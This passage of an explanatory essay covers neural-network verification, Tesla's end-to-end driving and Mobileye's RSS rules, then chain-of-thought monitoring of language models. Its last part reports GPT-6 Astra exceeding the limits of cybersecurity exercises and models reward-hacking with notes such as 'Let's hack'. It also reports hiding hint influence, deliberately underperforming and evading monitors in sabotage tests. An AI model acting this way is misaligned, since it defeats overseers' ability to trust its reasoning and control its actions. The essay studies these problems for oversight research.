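An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a network gets wrong, even though it handled the original correctly. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers described the problem in 2013, and it has shaped much of the work on verification since.

Most proofs about networks concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input whose values each differ from those of x by no more than a small limit δ. Katz and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. For one of them, changing each value by up to 0.05 could alter the advice, but changing each by up to 0.025 could not.

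This focus exists partly because image recognition, like driving, has no full specification. If a person has labelled one photograph as a stop sign, that label can replace a general definition, and the network's answer should stay the same when each pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker.

Robustness to smaller input changes is also easier to verify. Suppose the inputs in the worked example range only from 0.7 to 0.9 for x₁ and from 0 to 0.2 for x₂. Both sums are then always positive, so both units are active and y is 2x₁, which leaves one case to check instead of four. Similarly, in the ACAS Xu tests, Reluplex took about four hours to prove robustness for one of the five inputs with changes of up to 0.1, but six seconds with changes of up to 0.01.

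A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to a given one, so it does not show that the network will recognise a different stop sign. A network can also be locally robust and still wrong, if it gives the same wrong answer for the original photograph and every slightly altered copy. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once. This requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and they succeeded only with small networks.

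### What the tools can verify now

Since 2020 an annual competition has measured progress on a shared set of problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track and nine in a second one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 11 teams entered 13 tools the following year. That year's main track contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks, and the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in the other 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds and splits cases where the bounds are too loose.

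| Problem set | Weights per network | Property | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Small changes, expected trends and output ranges | 62 of 62 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | The generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes | 160 of 200 |

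The ACAS Xu networks are no longer a difficult test. Three tools solved all 186 problems in less than two minutes each, including some that had taken days or remained unsolved in the original work.

The overall figure of 94 percent does not measure the share of real networks that people can verify, because the organisers of each problem set chose networks and properties that suited the tools. One set uses vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its creators gave them only two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. Another set, on a robot's camera, includes movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

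The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but some of its problems involve changes to only a single pixel. The image generators have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs that vary. By contrast, the best tool solved only 38 of 60 hard problems about small changes to images, on networks trained specifically to be robust.

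That kind of training can also reduce accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, the most accurate of these networks classified 85 percent correctly, and a verifier could confirm robustness to changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 for 60 percent of the photographs. When researchers trained networks to withstand changes of 8 levels instead, accuracy fell to about 57 percent, and the verifier could confirm robustness for about 35 percent.

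Verification tools can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported results from one of the leading tools and one from the winner. If a tool reports an input that violates a property, the organisers can check by running the network on it. A report that a property holds is harder to check, and the organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to supply a proof that another program can verify. Such proofs matter more as the tools become harder to review. Bak's group used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second with 3,108 solved problems.

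### Aviation rules for learned components

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA intends these to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems while maintaining the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace reports that the public had three months to comment.

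EASA's proposal is a general framework covering assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the framework applies to systems that learn from data, whether the AI assists a person (Level 1) or works together with one (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

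In September 2026, EASA presented its approach at a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur (EASA, 2026). Its paper still described the 2025 document as a notice of proposed amendment, and also mentioned a proposed third edition of EASA's technical guidance. A network that advised a pilot would probably fit one of the two levels, but an unmanned aircraft that made ACAS Xu's turns without human involvement would probably fall outside both.

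## Driving software: hand-written code replaced by a trained network

The collision avoidance networks received distances and speeds, but a self-driving car must start from camera images. Engineers usually split its work into perception, which finds the lanes, cars and people in the images, and planning, which decides what to do about them. Neural networks took over perception first. Hand-written planning code lasted longer, and Tesla replaced most of its planning code only in 2024.

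### ALVINN and the grass verge

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a road-following network from Carnegie Mellon University, did both jobs at once. *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network* describes a version that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and passed it through five hidden units to 30 output units, which together indicated a steering direction. This version had 4,950 connections, less than half as many as a single ACAS Xu network. ALVINN learned from a person's driving.

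Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes Pomerleau's 1991 tests of the system in a Humvee. He would train it for a few minutes and then let it steer. This went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. He found the cause only after testing the network's responses to many images. The network had been using the grass beside the road to find the road's direction, so the appearance of the bridge made it steer wrongly.

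A person could have printed all of ALVINN's weights on a few dozen pages, but none was labelled with what it represented, such as "grass". Pomerleau's findings about one trained copy might also not have held for the next, because Pomerleau (1988) reported in *ALVINN* that the network's internal representation differed dramatically depending on the training conditions.

Today's verification tools could probably handle a network of this size if someone could specify exactly what to prove. "Stay on the road" is clear to a driver, but a proof would need a definition of which of all possible images show a road and where the road goes in each.

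Nobody can write such a definition for a pedestrian either. A pedestrian can appear as a few dark pixels at night or a pair of legs behind a van, while a life-sized figure on a poster is not a pedestrian. Developers therefore specify perception by example. People label many images, and the developers measure how often the network agrees with the labels. This gives an error rate on similar images but does not define the correct answer for other images. A hand-written detector would also lack that definition and would usually make more mistakes. Scientific American reports the view among computer scientists that transparent methods can work well on problems already described as abstract facts but are worse at extracting those facts from raw data.

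Perception never had a written specification, so none was lost when it moved to neural networks. Planning, by contrast, can start from statements such as "the light is red", and traffic law already specifies what a driver must do in that case.

### What Tesla replaced

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, a single network trained end to end on millions of video clips now drives the car on city streets, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". End-to-end training means that the network learns the whole path from camera images to driving. According to Electrek, the main difference from earlier versions was that programmers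 no longer coded the car's controls.

Elon Musk gave a similar account during a demonstration drive that InsideEVs covered. He said that version 11 had explicit code for roundabouts and that version 12 had "basically none" of the 300,000 lines. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla's highway driving still relied on written commands until the end of September 2024, months after the city version had switched. All of these statements come from Tesla or repeat its claims, and they don't establish whether some written safety checks still surround the network.

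Tesla has not published the old code, but an invented line of planning code can show what engineers were able to do with it:

*IF the car is about to enter a roundabout AND another car will reach the entry within 4 seconds, THEN wait.*

An engineer can read this and object that 4 seconds is too short in the rain. A unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code, can supply arrival times of 3.9 and 4.1 seconds and confirm that the car waits only in the first case. If a car pulls out in front of someone, the engineer can look up the arrival time the program recorded at that moment. If it recorded 6 seconds but the video shows 2, perception was wrong. If the recorded time was correct, the fault is in the planning code, and the engineer can look for the line that let the car go.

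A network trained end to end has no line of code for roundabouts and no stored figure of 4 seconds. It can also decide without producing a list of nearby cars and their arrival times, so engineers may be unable to check its perception separately from its planning.

Engineers have other methods, all of which work mostly from outside the network. They can run it in a simulator, count how often it fails on real roads, and replay a recorded incident to see whether a new version repeats the mistake. To repair a fault, they add clips of the correct behaviour and retrain. The retrained network may then handle a roundabout it used to get wrong but do worse at a junction nobody thought to replay, because retraining can change any of the weights.

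Replacing hand-written code with a trained network affects even rules that are easy to write down, such as stopping at a stop sign. During Musk's demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla said that only 0.5 percent of people in the company's data come to a full stop. In written code, a full stop is one condition on the car's speed. A network that imitates ordinary drivers will learn to roll through unless engineers choose its training clips to prevent this, and they then have to test whether that worked.

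For planning, the change removed code that people could inspect, though it is less clear how much of it they had checked. The old code ran to 300,000 lines, or 6,000 pages at 50 lines a page, and XCON had become hard to change with only 6,200 rules. There is no public evidence that Tesla had proved any property of the old code.

### A learned driver inside written rules

The main alternative keeps a learned planner but puts written limits around it. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, build it from five rules of common sense:

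1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

They then turn the rules into mathematics. For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane is

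d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. Before it responds, the rear car travels 7.6 metres and speeds up to 25.6 metres per second. It then travels another 81.9 metres while braking. The front car needs 39.1 metres to stop, so the gap has to be at least about 50 metres. Whenever the gap is smaller, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again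 or the car has stopped.

The proof is short because the front car can brake harder than the rear car has to. Once the two speeds are equal, the rear car is faster from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and checking those two moments is enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to prove that no collision occurs along the lane. Its method also extends the proof to the compiled code.

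Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that RSS can be applied to any planner, and that the car will then never cause an accident. In slides from NIST, the US standards institute, an AI-based planner proposes an action and a separate checker tests whether it is safe. If it isn't, the car carries out the response that the rules require. People then need to verify the checker but don't need to read the planner. Rushby proposed the same division for the program that loaded army aircraft.

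Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a car never cause an accident, which is weaker than requiring that it never be in one. If a car is surrounded by others and they close in, it cannot avoid a collision, and under RSS the other cars are to blame.

### What the formula assumes about perception

The checker needs the position of the front car as input. Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that RSS assumes the distance is known. If the perception network fails to detect a stopped lorry, the checker has no front car to put into the formula and will approve an action that leads to a crash.

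Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately. They would test it offline on recorded and labelled data, and have at least two independent subsystems detect every object. If each subsystem misses something dangerous in one hour out of 30,000, and the misses are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could then measure each subsystem's failure rate with on the order of 100,000 hours of data, according to the Mobileye paper. But this calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated, and heavy snow can affect several sensors at once.

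Koopman and colleagues also found a case where the formula fails. If the rear car has the better brakes, the two cars can collide while braking even though their calculated stopping points are safely apart. With Hasuo's values, but with the rear car braking at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The rear car needs about 0.7 metres, because it gets that much closer to the front car before its better brakes take effect. The original proof is valid because it assumes that the front car brakes harder, but someone who applied the formula without checking that assumption could cause a collision.

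Road conditions matter far more. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* calculates the gap between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, assuming a half-second response time and a front car that can brake at up to 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Braking the rear car can count on | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
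| 0.05 g (ice) | 695.3 m |

A car that always drove as if the road were icy would be useless on a dry motorway. Koopman and colleagues therefore suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories and proving that the car is safe within each. The car must still rely on perception to decide which category it is in, such as whether there is ice ahead, and it can be wrong.

### The case for training end to end

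Supporters of learned systems argue that much of what people do well cannot be put into rules. On Musk's demonstration drive, the car waited at a roundabout for two approaching cars, then went ahead when it was clear, although nobody had written code for roundabouts. In Scientific American, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat says that a doctor can give some reasons for a diagnosis, but that it still takes 20 years to train a good doctor because the information isn't in books. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, adds that people trust their own brains all the time without knowing how they work. Both were talking about science, but the argument fits driving well, because examiners license people after a road test without checking how their brains work.

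A driving test works partly because examiners know a great deal about people. They can assume that someone who has learned to follow a road won't swerve at a bridge just because the grass beside the road has ended. ALVINN had driven well before it did exactly that, so an examiner can infer less about a network than about a person from good performance on ordinary roads. A fault in a network can also affect far more cars than one driver's bad habit, because a company can install the same network in millions of them.

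The stronger part of the argument is that a written rule which is safe in all conditions can make a car drive too cautiously to be usable, as the table of safe gaps shows. But this is an argument about where to set the limits, and Mobileye leaves the values in its formula to industry and regulators. A car can also have both a learned planner and a checker.

### What road miles can prove

Outsiders who cannot inspect a driving system can still count its crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who were promoting their own alternative, calculate how many miles of driving this takes. They put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour, which at 30 miles per hour is about one per 30 million miles.

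Even 30 million miles without a fatal accident would not be enough for a firm conclusion, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has about a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without one. Testers would need about 90 million miles without a fatal accident to be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than a human driver. Mobileye thinks society will demand a car that is a thousand times safer, and showing that would raise the basic figure from 30 million miles to 30 billion.

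The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 30 million miles in less than six weeks, but 30 billion miles would take about a century. The robotaxis also run different companies' software, so their miles do not all count towards the same system.

Road miles can therefore support a claim that one large fleet is roughly as safe as human drivers, and can do so sooner for minor crashes because they are more common. They are much weaker evidence about rare dangers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing even one line of planning code means counting miles from zero again, because nobody can be sure what else the change affects. That seems too strict for a small edit that engineers can read and trace, but more reasonable for a retrained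 network.

The miles also have to be comparable. Fortune examined Musk's claim that FSD was improving exponentially, using figures from a website that tracks how far the cars travel between critical interventions by the driver. For city driving alone, the distance rose from 21 miles to 40, a smaller gain than the combined figures suggested. Some of the older data also predated the highway software's switch to a neural network. Because a person supervises FSD, its crash record measures the driver and the software together.

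### What regulators have required and found

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and road trials, and their simulators must meet credibility criteria. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, a data recorder in each vehicle, and continuous monitoring after the vehicles go on sale.

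*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) explains that the rules centre on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach "technology neutral" in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (University of Warwick, 2026). A manufacturer can therefore use written code or a trained network, as long as the evidence is good enough. The motoring federation FIA cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology.

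The Korea Herald notes that the rules exclude assisted systems such as FSD. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese government is drafting mandatory domestic standards with more detailed technical requirements, as well as measures against misuse by drivers.

The United States backed the UN rules but does not yet have its own national performance standard. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million project to help develop one. For now, fully self-driving cars with ordinary controls need no special approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates when problems appear.

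In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, described in Sina's *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas* (2026). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A separate investigation into poor visibility covered 3.2 million cars by March 2026 and had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to Soha's *Tesla drivers doze off and let the car drive itself*.

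These numbers show that the failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many went unreported. They also do not show whether the older, hand-written version ran fewer red lights. Some owners complained that the system misread the signal, and others that it failed to stop completely. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a car failed to recognise a red light or recognised it and drove on.

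The same difficulty arises with a newer complaint about Tesla's driverless taxis. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* reports that in October 2026 NHTSA began looking into claims that the taxis exceed the speed limit near schools. The petitioner submitted three videos. Hand-written planning code would normally contain a line that compares the car's speed with the limit. The videos may prove that a car was speeding, but an engineer would need more evidence to find out whether it had missed the sign or had learned from human drivers to ignore it.

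## Language models: readable reasoning from unreadable weights

When a neural network trained end to end drives a car, engineers have a record of what the car did but no explanation of why. A language model's weights are no more readable than the driving network's, but the model can write out its reasoning before it acts, which is one of its advantages over reinforcement-learning agents.

### Instructions, concepts and written reasoning

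When developers train a reinforcement-learning agent from scratch, they can tell it what they want only through a numerical reward. Suppose a company trains an agent to free up disk space and gives it a point for every gigabyte it clears. Deleting the payroll records earns points, so the agent may learn to delete them. The company can add a penalty for deleting those records, but then it has to think of every other file that matters.

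With a language model, the company can write "free up space, but keep anything people still need". Nobody has to define payrolls or what companies keep, because the model's training text contained a great deal about both. Plain-language instructions and learned human concepts make the task easier to specify, but they don't help anyone show that the model meets the specification. "Anything people still need" is too vague for a proof, and what the model does with the phrase depends on its weights.

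OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. AISI gave Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. Astra took harmful actions beyond the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions therefore made such actions much rarer but did not eliminate them, and the test covered only one kind of task.

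Written reasoning helps with checking. In a group of runs especially likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning mentioned the limits of the exercise every time, and the model still often exceeded them. A reader can see that it had not simply overlooked the limits. Nobody could tell this about the speeding taxis. The reasoning also often mentioned that the targets might be simulated, so the institute could not say whether Astra would act the same way against real ones.

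All of this depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what the model computed. MYCIN's explanations reflected its computation because the program took them from the rules it had used to make the decision. A language model generates its reasoning from the same unreadable weights as its answer, so researchers have to find out by experiment how far to trust it. They can't rely on proof instead, because today's verification tools struggle even with transformers of two or three layers.

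### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues for reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. Its roughly forty authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. Their main argument is based on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models.

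A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes vectors (lists of numbers) up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed, both for this token and for earlier ones, but no result passes from a higher layer down to a lower one. To build on a finished result, the model has to write a token and process it as input with the rest of the text.

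Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step of a calculation. A task with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then needs ten passes through the layers. At least nine written tokens have to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. Layers do not correspond so neatly to steps in practice, but the limit is real, so the model has to use the text as working memory for hard enough tasks.

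People may still misunderstand a model's written reasoning, because the model could in principle use words to mean something other than their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, since training on human writing gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. A bigger worry is that some reasoning always takes place inside the model's layers, so the text could contain only the harmless part of it.

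Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they do not need to. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tasks. People have caught real misbehaviour by reading such reasoning, but this tendency is a weaker basis for safety than a need to reason in writing, because further training could remove the tendency.

Such phrases appear partly because of how developers train reasoning models. During reinforcement learning, developers typically reward only the final result. This pushes a model to keep a bad plan out of its answer but puts no direct pressure on it to keep the plan out of its reasoning. Earlier language models reasoned in text only when a user asked them to, and they had learned to make all their output, including that reasoning, look helpful and harmless.

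A monitor, usually another language model, can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious before the model acts. As with testing, people learn much more when the monitor finds a problem, such as a plan to cheat, than when it finds nothing. This is particularly true when the task is easy enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring such tasks does not produce strong evidence of safety. Unlike testing, monitoring can also catch a bad intention in a run that happens to end well.

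### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought gives the real reason for an answer by adding a hint to the question. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "I think the answer is A". If the model switches to A but its reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the question and then justify it with an argument unrelated to the cue. Lanham and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases the written steps probably did not produce the answer.

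Reasoning models did better, though how much better is uncertain. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment that found the reasoning of three such models substantially more faithful than that of ordinary models, meaning that it more often matched how they reached the answer. But the experiment used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran its own hint experiments in 2025, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites them as evidence that a reasoning model can still hide the factors behind its answers.

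A monitor may not need a faithful account of everything if the text contains the information it checks for. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it, legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, whether the text leaves anything out). *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines the steps from a model's computation to its text and from the text to the monitor, and finds limits at each step. A weak monitor could fail even when the text matches the computation well.

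Wang and colleagues use a score that shows how such a measurement works. Let p₀ be the share of runs in which the model gives the right answer without a hint, and p₁ the share with one. Of the right answers given with the hint, at least this fraction must be due to it:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Let f be the fraction of those right answers whose reasoning the monitor flags as relying on the hint. The score is f / R, capped at 1. If the hint raises the share of right answers from 40 to 80 percent, R is 0.5, and a monitor that flags 30 percent of the right answers scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The score does not count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 1. OpenAI's measure counts both missed cases and false alarms.

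A monitor may miss something important even when a model cannot do a task without writing out some of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in models with up to 31 billion parameters. These results weaken the argument from working memory, which establishes only that some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, so they do not show how often a monitor would miss a dangerous plan.

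### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests that the system card gives as evidence, Astra carried out a range of tasks, and a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it or whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI then compared the second model's answers with the known facts.

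Monitors given only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of text. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed. It remained in a test with health questions, where a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument. Turpin and colleagues had found the same failure three years earlier.

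Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but part of that improvement came from flaws in the tests. Monitors with access to everything, which is how OpenAI monitors the model in use, generally did worse with Astra.

Other tests measured abilities that could make monitoring fail in future.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: share of reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens that follow an instruction about how to write them | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
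| AISI: share of samples that follow such an instruction | – | 48% | 93% |
| AISI: time horizon for maths problems solved without written reasoning | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The instructions in the first two rows are harmless, such as to reason only in lowercase letters while solving a science problem. A model that can do this may also be able to keep other things out of its reasoning. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this kind of control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the monitoring test. The rise to 60.9 percent is therefore a warning sign, but it does not measure how much monitorability has been lost.

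The last row is directly relevant to the argument from working memory. The time horizon is the length of problem, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. When neither model writes anything for a monitor to read, Astra can solve problems almost nine times as long as Sol can. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. It also found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

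OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being reliably detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage exercises. But it could not hide work that required long written reasoning, and a monitor with full access caught it every time OpenAI told it to secretly solve hard maths problems while doing another job. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning, but by AISI's measure the range of such tasks has just grown a great deal.

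OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and found little, but did not consider this substantial evidence either way. In 41.1 percent of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo could measure this only because Astra wrote its reasoning down. A model that reasoned silently might behave well because it suspected a test, and the evaluators would not find out.

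### How training can spoil the text

The value of the chain of thought depends partly on developers not rewarding or penalising its content during training. Suppose a developer penalises every run in which the model's reasoning contains a plan to cheat on a coding test. A run avoids the penalty if the model does not cheat, or if it cheats without writing down the plan. If cheating still earns a higher reward, training will favour cheating without a written plan, and the monitor will flag fewer runs even though the model still cheats.

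Training can also affect the written reasoning indirectly. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look better may change the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues add that if developers use a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks, over many training runs they may produce models whose faults the monitor cannot detect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists further causes, including developers accidentally letting the chain of thought influence the grading. In the paper's own experiments, a reward that did not match what the developers wanted was another cause.

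Leaving the reasoning text ungraded may not be enough to keep it readable. A reward for correct answers doesn't require the steps to be in readable English, and in earlier experiments language models trained on such rewards drifted away from it. Pretraining on human writing works against this drift, but developers are spending more and more on the reinforcement learning that follows.

The causes of lost monitorability are still poorly understood. OpenAI is fairly confident that it avoided the best-known mistake, putting significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, when it trained Astra. Yet it reports that Astra's control over that text increased during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models. This control grew along with Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

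Korbak and colleagues accept that training a model to reason in better ways, by grading its reasoning text, might make it safer, and that this could sometimes be worth a small loss of monitorability. A developer who made that trade would need a measure of monitorability good enough to tell whether the loss was small.

### Reasoning that stays in vectors

A design change called latent reasoning could remove the need for models to reason in text. When a transformer writes a token, it reduces a large vector to one choice from its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. In latent reasoning, the model passes vectors directly from one step to the next, so it can keep far more of its intermediate work, but a monitor cannot read that work as text.

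A looped language model does this by running its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes each token. A stack of L layers run T times has an effective depth of L × T. Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model from ByteDance, normally runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. In the earlier example of 1,000 dependent steps and 100 layers, four loops would allow 400 steps per token, so the model would need only three passes, with as few as two written tokens between them instead of nine.

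Wang and colleagues tested whether more loops make a model harder to monitor. They ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight sets of questions that contained hints or extra conditions. In the hardest tests, they also told the models to conceal what had influenced them. For the smaller model, monitorability fell on three of the eight sets:

| Questions | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
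|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five sets changed little. Neither changes in accuracy nor the length of the text explained the drops. In some examples with more loops, the model presented the hint as a check on its own answer or did not mention it.

Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is less reliable because the models differed in their training data and in many other ways. Together, the results suggest that extra loops can make it easier for a model to conceal something when it is trying to, at least on some tasks. The Ouro models are tiny compared with Astra and still write out long chains of thought, so the results are weak evidence about a large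 model designed to do most of its reasoning in vectors.

Such a model may not be far off. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, although Wang and colleagues describe this as speculation. The safety experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. In the 2025 position paper, both men and their co-authors had asked developers to weigh the loss of monitorability before adopting a new design.

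OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning text. That statement leaves open whether these changes contributed to the jump in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for a safety case, the kind of argument that the new UN rules require from makers of driverless cars. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that nobody can yet build a robust safety case on such monitoring. Developers would have to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and that future models will keep reasoning in text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each.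 OpenAI's system card already gives outsiders some of this information, but the company chose what to measure and did most of the measuring itself.

### What researchers can recover from the weights

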